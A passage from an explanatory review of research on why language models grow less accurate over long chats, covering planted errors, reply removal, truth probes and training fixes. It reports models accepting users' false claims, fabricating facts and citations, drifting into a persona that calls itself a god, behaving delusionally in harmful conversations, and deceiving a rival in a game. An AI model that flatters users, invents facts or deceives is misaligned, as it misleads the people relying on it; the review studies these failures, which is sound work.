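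The way the researchers chose these questions exaggerates the overall decline, because GPT-4o started with a contradiction score of zero on all 85 and could only get worse when it answered again. But this would affect all three versions equally, so it cannot explain why related errors did more damage than unrelated information. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that an earlier falsehood in the transcript can lead a model to state false facts when answering a question it can otherwise answer well. However, it tested only one model, which is now old, on a small set of questions.

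Chen and colleagues also checked unaltered conversations. Final answers tended to be better when the model's earlier answers had been better, with a correlation of 0.36. This is much weaker evidence, because a model that knows a topic well will tend to answer both the earlier questions and the last one correctly, even if the transcript has no effect.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, dealt with this problem by using only short factual questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular false answer until the model accepted it. The researchers saved the conversation at that point, edited it in several ways and asked the original question again. The final message was always the same and included an instruction to disregard any earlier claims. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, a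 small model from Meta.

| Earlier turns in the transcript | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the user's false claims and the model's acceptance | 16 |
| Only the original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| None | 41 |

The model had the right answer available in most cases, so a gap in knowledge cannot explain the low score after the full conversation. But the full conversation was also the longest, and it contained both the user's pressure and the model's own false answer. The difference between 32 and 41 could be due to chance. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same experiment showed no clear difference between the full and neutral conversations, so the result may not apply to other models.

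A further comparison points more clearly to content. The researchers tested two versions of 167 conversations in which a model had accepted a falsehood. The false claims appeared as assertions in one version and as unverified quotations in the other. The models gave the false answer in 70 cases after the assertions and in 13 after the quotations. The quotations also carried a warning, which may have made the models less likely to repeat the claims.

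A wrong earlier reply can lead a model to answer incorrectly even when it has the evidence it needs. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a test in which models received complete evidence for each question. Adding a confident wrong answer under the assistant's name made the model Nemotron lose 102 correct answers and gain 18, a net drop in accuracy of 16.1 percentage points.

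### Taking out the model's own replies

Planted errors show how a model reacts to a particular falsehood. We can measure how much the model's own replies help or hurt overall by removing them all and comparing the results. Şenol's 48 math problems, taken from the set Laban and colleagues used, allow this comparison for three models.

| Model | Problems solved with its replies kept | Problems solved without them |
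|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (69%) | 43 of 48 (90%) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (85%) | 46 of 48 (96%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (6%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large to be. Their direction matches the results of Huang and colleagues, who left out replies from both real and simulated chats. Because the user still gave the information in pieces, the experiment also suggests that this is not the only cause of the losses Laban and colleagues found.

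Şenol's experiment does not show that false statements in the replies caused the harm. When its earlier replies were in the transcript, Mistral-7B often said that it needed more information even after the user had supplied the last piece, but it gave an answer when they were removed. It may have been repeating its earlier requests for information, which had been reasonable when it made them. Şenol also notes that removing the replies changes the length of the input and the positions of the user's messages.

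A second experiment by Şenol used much longer conversations. In each of 100 turns, the user reported changes to something such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, then asked about its current state. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 conversations. All three answered about 60 percent of questions correctly over the first five turns, but only about 10 percent after turn 20. Accuracy also collapsed in conversations where the questions stayed easy, so harder questions were not the cause.

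When the models answered the same questions from a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, their accuracy after turn 20 was between 65 and 71 percent. This shows how much accuracy a model can lose by working from a long transcript, but not why, because the summary was shorter, contained none of the model's earlier errors and did not require the model to track dozens of changes. Şenol did not run a version that removed only the model's replies, so the share of the collapse due to self-conditioning is unknown.

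This drop in accuracy would have been hard for a user to notice. As GPT-4o-mini went from 61 to 8 percent correct, its replies to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, so a user who asked again and got a similar reply would have been falsely reassured.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a model's replies on a larger scale and with newer models. It used the instructions from Laban and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Giving the instructions in pieces still lowered the scores of all five, by amounts ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1.

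The researchers then took 2,973 finished conversations and replaced every model reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. Giving the instructions in pieces had lowered the score by about 0.19 on average, so removing the content of the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of that loss.

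That small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores for calls to software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for writing code fell by 0.133, probably because earlier replies contained working code that the model could build on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 overall, while the other four models gained. On tasks scored only as right or wrong, replacing the model's own replies turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures.

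Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it runs again. To measure this, the researchers took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and had it write the final reply again with the transcript unchanged. Replacing the earlier replies produced scores 0.358 higher than this rerun. The gain is large because the researchers had selected conversations that had gone wrong, but rerunning the model does not fully explain it.

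Li and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from shortening the transcript. In 264 conversations, they compared replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" and replacing it with the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. The single word raised scores by 0.069 and the repeated word by 0.068. In these conversations, the replies' content affected scores, while their length made almost no difference. The replacements matched the originals in words, not tokens, and a page of "Acknowledged" is unusual input for a model, but either problem would more likely have made the two results differ than agree.

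The researchers then replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when the instruction came in pieces. On average, 31.5 percent of the replacements in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6 percent made no difference and 10.8 percent lowered it. At least one replacement helped in 63.7 percent of the conversations. In 48.4 percent of the conversations scored only as right or wrong, replacing a single earlier reply turned failure into success.

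These percentages overstate how often a single reply was the cause, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and any of the reruns could have succeeded by luck. The average gain was 0.148 compared with the original conversations. In the 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the gain over an unedited rerun was smaller, at 0.085, but still too large to be due to chance. Replies that made a difference were about as likely to be far from the end of the conversation as close to it, so an early mistake can matter as much as a recent one.

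Newer models seem less likely to stick to their earlier answers, but they still sometimes do. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports a test about videos that gave models new information contradicting an answer they had already given. Fourteen models with publicly available weights repeated the contradicted answer 29 to 65 percent of the time. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, did so 15 to 29 percent of the time.

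### How much of this applies to invented facts?

Most of these experiments test calculation, coding or the use of software tools, rather than whether a model invents facts. They show that errors in a transcript can lead to more errors even when its length stays the same, but they don't measure how much such errors raise the chance that a model will invent a book or a court case.

Reasoning before answering may help much less with obscure facts than it did with the running total. The tasks usually supply everything needed for a right answer, so a model with a wrong running total can recover by going back to the list of numbers. But if a model has invented the name of a bridge's foreman, there may be nothing in the transcript or in its weights to correct it. In *KnowMT-Bench*, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was not consistently more accurate on facts than DeepSeek-V3, which does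 not.

A fall in accuracy also includes failures that are not falsehoods, because a study that counts only right answers treats refusals and hedges as errors. In an earlier run of the experiment by Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, models answered 126 questions again after accepting a false answer. They were right 68 times and repeated the falsehood 20 times, but they declined or hedged 36 times. In the tests with complete evidence, the model gpt-oss failed to answer 67 questions correctly when a user insisted on a wrong answer, though it had otherwise got them right. It declined to answer 34 of these and adopted the user's claim in only 19. Mistral's requests for more information in Şenol's experiment are another example of failures that are not falsehoods.

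The few studies that look directly at fabrication give mixed results. Fan and colleagues found that false citations became more common over three turns, but they did not edit the earlier turns to find out why. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question fixed and changed the earlier turns. In its test of Llama 3.1, fabrication carried over only weakly, while refusals and agreement with the user did so more strongly. The factual experiment on GPT-4o found a much larger effect when the earlier error was about the same subject as the question. These findings are compatible if a fabrication mainly encourages closely related ones.

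An experiment within single replies shows why invented facts may behave differently. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then made further claims. They changed the first wrong fact and had the model write the rest again. Replacing it with the correct fact cut the share of answers with later errors from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, as we would expect if the first error had caused the rest.

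But replacing the model's first error with a different wrong fact reduced later mistakes about as much as replacing it with the truth. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact by itself, the models knew it in only 2 of the 111 cases. On these obscure questions, the first error came from missing knowledge, and the particular falsehood the model stated then affected how many others followed.

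## Does the model still have the right answer when it gives a false one?

Sadi and colleagues tested whether their models knew a fact by asking for it separately, and Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's false factors in the same way. Such checks show what a model can say in another context, but not what happens to the right answer while the model writes the wrong one. Suppose a model says, late in a long chat, that a footbridge opened in 1911 when it opened in 1894. If the model's internal state still singles out 1894, the transcript has overridden something the model knew, as the first two explanations require. If nothing inside the model singles out 1894, even in a new chat, the model doesn't know the date. In a middle case, 1894 is one weak candidate among several, and the transcript leads the model to choose another.

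### Reading a property from activations

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Each layer adds to the list from the layer before, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. Activations depend on the input, so the same question produces different activations after different transcripts. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for recognized names are patterns in these numbers.

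To look for a property such as truth, researchers collect the activations for many statements that they have labeled true or false. They then fit a simple formula called a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of fitted weights and b is a constant. If the probe gives high scores to true statements that it was not fitted on, the activations contain information correlated with truth. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues used this kind of method to show that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, though the signals carried over poorly from one dataset to another.

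A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with truth in its examples, such as whether the model would normally give that answer.

### False examples take effect in the later layers

The logit lens is a stricter test than a probe. It takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to them, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used it on 11 models, including GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion weights. They gave the models up to 40 labeled short texts, then a new text to classify, for instance by sentiment or topic. The example labels were all right in one version and all wrong in a consistent way in another, so that every positive review, say, was labeled "negative".

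In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. The two accuracies diverged at a depth the researchers call the critical layer, and accuracy after wrong examples then fell. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J classified an average of 65.5 percent of texts correctly after right examples and 37.4 percent after wrong ones. When the researchers switched off every layer after the 16th, accuracy after wrong examples rose to 47.7 percent.

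The researchers traced part of the drop to attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their false labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1 percent of the model's heads, narrowed the gap between results with right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9 percent. Removing five random heads made little difference. The researchers had chosen the five using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, so the same heads evidently copy labels in many tasks.

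These results fit the idea that the model arrives at a better answer and then replaces it. But stopping early recovered only about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J lost, and 40 consistent examples also look like an instruction to swap the labels. The models are old, and sorting texts, as they did here, requires much less knowledge than naming a bridge's foreman.

### When a truth probe reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied probes to chat in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and wrote yes/no questions balanced between the two answers. After each question they had the model read "Yes" and, separately, "No", and a probe scored the activations at that word. The probe's margin is the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one, summed over the questions. A negative margin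 means the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall.

The researchers first fitted a probe on ordinary questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative. The probe may have been detecting the expected answer, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to find a signal that tracked the truth in both.

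Even the new probe reversed during longer conversations. In one prewritten conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for questions about chakras turned negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly.

| Questions | Correct in a new chat | Correct after the chakra conversation |
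|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A model that had lost all information about chakras would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right by guessing. This model got every question wrong, so it must have had some way of telling the two answers apart. It could still have represented the truth and given the opposite, or it could have represented only what a believer in chakras would say.

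Lampinen and colleagues favor a role-play explanation, in which the model's activations adapt to the character it is playing. When the researchers replayed an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, presumably because it was plainly fiction. After one more turn in which the model criticized its own replies about chakras, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative. The shifts were weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-weight one.

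Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some of them deliberately extreme, and read the activations after the answer was already in the text. They could not confirm that the changes in the activations caused the false answers. A probe's readings can also reverse without the model having lost the right answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied models that deceived a rival in a game, and used a second probe to recover the true value from the same activations that the first had read backwards.

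A high probe score can also be misleading. Tran fitted a probe to tell right from wrong answers in the first turn of a chat, then applied it unchanged after the user had asked the model to answer again. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to the right one. For this model, the probe seemed to track whichever answer the model ended up giving. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

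The persistent errors in Tran's study look like cases of ignorance. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 questions wrongly in the first turn and was still wrong when asked again, and a new chat corrected none of these errors. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94 percent of these questions, but also on 62 percent of those it had answered correctly. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent of the errors, depending on the wording. That is poor evidence that the model recognized the answer, because it also gave up many right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one.

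### Do false answers follow one another?

If a false answer leaves a model in a state that makes further falsehoods likely, false answers should come in runs. *Old Habits Die Hard* looked for such runs in conversations made of trivia questions, ordered so that each question resembled the one before. It treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, a false answer and a right answer. In a Markov chain, the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

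The researchers added the chance that a false answer follows a false one to the chance that a right answer follows a right one. This sum is called the trace, after the matrix of probabilities it comes from. If the previous answer makes no difference, the trace is exactly 1. Otherwise, the amount above 1 is the difference that the previous answer makes:

trace − 1 = P(false | previous false) − P(false | previous right)

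On the Natural Questions dataset, three open models gave a false answer 74 percent of the time after a false one and 62 percent of the time after a correct one. The trace was 1.13 on this dataset and 1.12 on TriviaQA. Refusals of harmful requests persisted far more, with a trace of almost 1.6. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces of 1.02 to 1.14 on the trivia questions.

However, similar questions tend to be similarly hard, so errors would cluster in these conversations even if no answer influenced the next. Suppose a model gets one third of the questions wrong on half of its topics and two thirds wrong on the other half. A false answer is then more likely to come from a hard topic, and the next question is on the same topic. The chance that a false answer follows a false one is

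(1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 + 2/3) = 5/9

The chance that a right answer follows a right one is also 5/9, so the trace is 10/9, or about 1.11. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore produce nearly all of the reported effect.

Two further tests in the paper help separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the influence of earlier answers. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated. In the other, they compared Llama 3.1's answers to the same question after a false answer and after a correct one. The table gives each behavior's range across the two datasets.

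| Measure | Fabrication | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, similar questions in a row | 1.12–1.13 | 1.57–1.59 | 1.14–1.33 |
| Trace, shuffled questions | 1.00–1.01 | 1.04–1.09 | 1.06–1.12 |
| Trace, same final question (Llama 3.1 only) | 1.03 | 1.05–1.17 | 1.13–1.20 |
| Angle between the two states | 6–14° | 34–67° | 15–28° |

Shuffling the questions removed almost all the persistence of fabrication. The researchers conclude that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing, but shuffling also breaks up runs of hard questions, which would have the same effect. Either way, a false answer made a false answer to an unrelated question only slightly more likely. With the final question held fixed, the trace for fabrication was about 1.03, so a false answer just before it raised the chance of another by about 3 percentage points.

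The researchers calculated the angle in the last row separately for each model and dataset. They averaged the activations at the first word of the answers that showed the behavior, did the same for the other answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. Larger angles correlated with larger traces (0.78 over 18 combinations of model and dataset). The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a wide separation between the two states makes it hard for the model to leave either one.

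When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same but the traces fell close to 1, which is evidence against that description. So a wide angle cannot be enough to keep a model in a state. It may instead reflect how different the two kinds of answer are. Refusals often open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", whereas a false name and a right one may look similar at the first word. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

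### Chains of false claims in one reply

Chakrabarti studied the same question within single long replies, using a larger model as a reference. For each token x that a model might write next, the paper defines

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the larger model's. A positive δ means that the model rates the token more highly than the larger model does. Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, the square of δ splits into two parts:

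mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's choices differ from the larger model's judgment on average. The variance measures how much that difference depends on which token the model picks. Suppose a model gives two names for a bridge's foreman a probability of 0.5 each, while the larger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, δ is −0.59 for the first name and 1.61 for the second. The mean is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the variance is 1.21. Most of the disagreement depends on which name the model picks, because it gives a good name and a bad one the same probability.

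Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and argues that the model cannot access it, because calculating it requires the larger model's probabilities. The model's own probabilities show only its apparent uncertainty, which is how widely they are spread over the candidates. This uncertainty jumps at the start of a reply's first false claim, but half of the jump disappears within one token, while the spread of δ takes three to five tokens to fall by half. One likely reason uncertainty drops so quickly is that once a model has written the start of an invented name, the rest is easy to predict.

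This makes later falsehoods harder to detect. One common method, semantic entropy, samples several replies and measures how much they disagree in meaning. Its scores were about 30 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run.

Chakrabarti measured how often false claims follow one another, using an automated judge that checked each claim by web search. The table covers four sizes of the Qwen3 model. It includes only replies that contain both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for some topics being harder than others.

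| Billions of weights | Next claim false after a supported claim | Next claim false after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises with model size mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after a supported one. The chance of a false claim after another false one also falls, from 80 to 50 percent across the full range of sizes. From 1.7 billion weights upward, the difference between the two chances hardly changes in percentage points. Part of that difference may still be due to harder facts, since one reply can move from well-known facts about a person to a run of obscure ones.

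On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75 percent for the largest, which has 32 billion weights. The largest model's error rate rose from 11 percent at the start of a reply to about 28 percent at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63 to about 72 percent. Even at the end of a reply, the largest model was far more accurate than the smallest was at the start. The paper's abstract begins, "Bigger language models are less reliable," but this is true only by Chakrabarti's measure of reliability, which is the relative increase in false claims from the start of a reply to the end. That increase was 153 percent for the largest model and 14 percent for the smallest.

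Chakrabarti also changed the models' probabilities as they wrote, reducing the variance of δ without changing its mean at points where a model disagreed strongly with the larger model. At the best setting for each of six models, this cut false claims in the rest of the reply by 35 to 74 percent. Increasing the variance gave little or no benefit in the four models that could be tested this way.

This is some evidence for the middle case, in which the right answer is one candidate among several. The method only reweights tokens that the smaller model could already have produced, so better continuations must often have been among them. But the method relied on the larger model to choose which tokens to make less likely, so the experiment does not show that the smaller model could have identified the true continuations by itself.

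### No single internal sign of a harmful reply

Li and colleagues also tested whether the "Acknowledged" replacements that improved a result changed Qwen3-14B's activations in a recognizable way. They compared the activations at the end of each later user message with and without the replacement, in tasks such as calling software tools, writing code and captioning tables.

Replacements that improved the result changed the later activations more than replacements that made no difference to it. The effect was small and appeared only when the researchers compared replacements within the same conversation or gave each task equal weight. It reversed when they pooled all the replacements, because the tasks differed in how often a replacement helped.

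The researchers then tried to undo the benefit by copying the original activations back into the edited conversation at a single point. They tested this most fully in the caption task, but the results there were too uncertain to show that those activations were responsible for the effect.

No other measurement worked across all three tasks. How much the model attended to a reply did not predict whether replacing it would help. A shift in attention among the earlier replies accompanied improvement only in the tool task, and the overall change in later activations was a clear sign only in the coding task. It is unknown whether an invented name or date would produce a more consistent signal.

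## Do a fresh start, a shorter transcript or better training restore accuracy?

Removing earlier turns should improve a model's answer if those turns caused the error, but should make no difference if the model never learned the fact. Attempts to fix long chats therefore also test the competing explanations. One of the earliest attempts came from Microsoft.

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies. Microsoft announced in a blog post to early users, *The new Bing & Edge*, that it was limiting each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day because "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the transcript. Users complained, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per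 session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

Microsoft's post describes what the company suspected but gives no accuracy figures to show whether the limit helped. Five turns are also more than enough for errors to appear. In HalluHard, false citations became more common by the third turn, and GPT-4o became much less reliable when Laban and colleagues split an instruction into just two messages.

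### Giving the model less of the conversation

Huang and colleagues tested less drastic cuts on logs of real chats about subjects such as math, coding, business and creative writing. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered messages from the second turn onward with five different versions of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one based on the full transcript and chose the better one.

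| History the model received | Replies compared with those based on the full transcript |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | – |
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous turn | Often about as good |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Deleting all the earlier turns did the most harm because most messages depended on something in them, though often only on the turn just before. Summaries worked well partly because the models stopped repeating their earlier replies, which made their new replies about a quarter shorter.

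GPT-5 rated the overall quality of each reply, so these results don't show how many fabrications the shorter histories prevented. The tested model wrote the summaries itself, so they could preserve its fabrications. For example, "The assistant recommended a biography of Telford" would keep an invented book in the transcript. Şenol's models did much better late in a long conversation when they worked from a summary, but that summary was correct.

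Huang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 150 chats for problems that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. Claude flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 percent). In 39 of them, GPT-5.2 had stuck to an earlier interpretation even though the user had changed or corrected the request. In another 30, it had reused unsuitable code, as in the t-SNE example.

Only 27 replies, or 3.7 percent, repeated a false claim. Direct repetition was also uncommon in the conversations that Fan and colleagues studied. Deleting old replies will therefore prevent many fabrications only if those replies also encourage new ones.

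The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length. All 96 problems in the three main categories disappeared, which they take as evidence that the content of the replies mattered, not their length. But an error counts as carried over only if an earlier reply contains it, so with those replies gone, GPT-5.2 could have stated a new falsehood without Claude flagging it. GPT-5.2 once apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, apparently treating the Wikipedia passages as its own words.

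Removing every reply also discards correct work, which probably explains why it turned some of Li and colleagues' successes into failures. Huang and colleagues trained a small program to predict when a model needs its earlier replies. Using it kept over 99 percent of the full transcript's performance with 87 percent of the tokens, which saves money but does not improve the answers.

Another option is to go back to an earlier point in a chat and continue from there. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) tested this on 30 simulated programming conversations with a distracting detour. Leaving out the detour cut the average history from 31 messages to 13 but raised the rated quality of the replies by only 2.5 percent.

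Shortening the transcript may matter more when the conversation has become delusional. For a test called DelusionEval, Stanford researchers replayed harmful conversations from real users. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behavior when it received more of the earlier conversation.

In the same test, GPT-4o behaved much better when it answered the same messages again, even though it had written most of the original replies. This is weak evidence that retrying fixes the problem, because the researchers had selected these conversations for having gone badly, and a second attempt was likely to look better whatever the chat history. Differences in the system prompt or in memory may also have contributed.

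### Finding the turn that went wrong

A more selective remedy is to remove only the mistake. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, describe a method called Loci for conversations in which an assistant has to work out what the user wants. They tested it mainly on the game Twenty Questions, in which the assistant asks yes/no questions, records what each answer rules out, and then makes a guess. If the assistant misreads an answer, it may rule out the thing the user has in mind, and no later question will bring it back.

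Suppose only "eagle" fits everything the assistant has recorded, and the user says that eagle is wrong. At least one record must then be mistaken. Let Nᵢ be the number of animals that would fit if record i were the only mistake. If there is exactly one mistake, and all animals and all records are equally likely to be the right and the wrong one respectively, the chance that record i is the mistake is

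Nᵢ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_T)

where T is the number of records. If eight animals fit after dropping "it can fly" and two fit after dropping "it is bigger than a cat", with none for the other records, the mistake is in the first with probability 0.8. Loci extends this reasoning to several mistakes at once. It deletes a record that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user about a doubtful one, and otherwise leaves the records alone.

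The researchers counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first failure. In the controlled game, they inserted the misreadings. In the free-form game, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and made its own mistakes. The third test used conversations about travel and other bookings, and the researchers again inserted the errors.

| Method | Controlled game | Free-form game | Booking conversations |
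|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check the records with the user, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

In the free-form game, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer steps than the best alternative, depending on the subject. Starting again did badly in both games because it discarded correct answers and the assistant could misread the new ones too. In the booking conversations, a few direct questions recovered everything the user had said, and only Loci did better than starting again. A fresh start is most useful when the user can easily restate what matters.

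Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own mistakes. When Loci, rather than the model, ranked the model's records by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took an average of 41.1 percent fewer steps. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misreading may also distort the model's diagnosis.

Loci requires a complete list of possible answers and a user who can recognize a wrong one. Someone who asks for the name of a bridge's foreman usually has no such list and can't tell when the name is wrong, so the method does not yet apply to invented facts.

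### Telling the model it is wrong

Most users would correct the model and carry on. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models math problems with some of the numbers changed, then having the user supply the right numbers one at a time. After all the corrections, four small open models solved between 59 and 81 percent of the problems.

To see why multi-turn conversations fail, the researchers collected failed conversations about problems the model usually solved when it received everything in one message. GPT-4o attributed more than 70 to 90 percent of these failures, depending on the setting, to the model's earlier replies. Some of those replies contained errors, while others were reasonable at the time but became misleading later. Because the selection excludes problems the model couldn't solve anyway, these percentages don't show how often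 missing knowledge causes failures in general.

Huang and colleagues report 39 cases in which a model stuck to an earlier interpretation, which is further evidence that correction can fail. Asking a model generally to look for problems also has mixed effects. Lampinen and colleagues found that a turn of self-criticism only partly reversed the change in a model's internal readings about chakras.

Telling the model in advance not to flatter the user is also unreliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested models on questions that hint at an answer, for example by adding "It is probably not the case." Telling the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence them made little difference to most and made some more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus improved the most but still leaned toward the user's view.

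Such an instruction can also make some answers worse. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), the user stated a wrong belief with each question. An instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate of correct answers turning wrong by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning off, it made DeepSeek and Doubao uncertain on about 21 percent of the questions they had answered correctly despite the user's belief. With reasoning on, it led Qwen and Doubao to change about 20 percent of their uncertain answers to wrong ones.

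These results favor rewording the question over adding a warning. If the question contains no false belief, the model has nothing to resist.

### Training on conversations that contain mistakes

Developers could also train models to ignore bad turns. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Sinha and colleagues suggested that rewarding correct results might explain why reasoning models resisted errors in their running totals. *Pigeonholing* tested this more directly. It trained three small models on multiple-choice questions, once in the ordinary way and once with wrong answers planted in the conversation, and rewarded only the right answer both times.

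This table shows the accuracy of the two versions when the transcript contained three wrong replies.

| Model | Logical reasoning, ordinary training | Logical reasoning, planted mistakes | Social reasoning, ordinary training | Social reasoning, planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5% | 42.8% | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 58.4% | 47.3% | 65.2% |

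In the paper, training with planted mistakes gave 43 percent higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning when the wrong answers were in the model's earlier replies, and 60 percent higher when they came from the user. These are relative gains, averaged over models and tasks. Social reasoning improved in all three models, but Qwen3-4B did not improve on logical reasoning.

Rewarding right answers was not enough by itself and could lower accuracy. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a school science question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 72 percent of the time before this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only right answers, lowered that to 14 percent, while training with planted mistakes raised it to 92 percent.

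The planted answer in these tests is always wrong, so a model could score better by learning to avoid whatever answer the transcript contains. That would make it less accurate in a normal chat, where most earlier answers are right. The researchers also found that the gains did not reliably help a model correct its own answers over several attempts. They explain that the model's errors mislead it, and that it may also have been unable to solve the problem in the first place. Training with planted mistakes only addresses the misleading effect of earlier errors.

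Chen and colleagues used what the model can do in a single turn as the standard for its replies in longer conversations. They kept only conversations about problems that the model solved more often when it received everything in one message. During training, the reward for a final reply of n tokens was

reward = c + α(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each p is the probability that the original model would have given to that token after receiving the whole problem in one message. The second term is therefore high when the reply resembles what the model would have written without the misleading history. The constant α is small enough that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one.

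Across four small models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score on math and coding conversations by about 8 to 12 percentage points, and the single-turn term added another 2 to 5. Although the models had trained only on math, Qwen3-4B's coding score rose from 37 to 55 percent with the full method. Training also worked about as well without the term c, so the models could improve without being told which answers were right. They must already have had the ability, as the transcript explanations predict for these problems. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot take a model beyond what it can do in a single turn.

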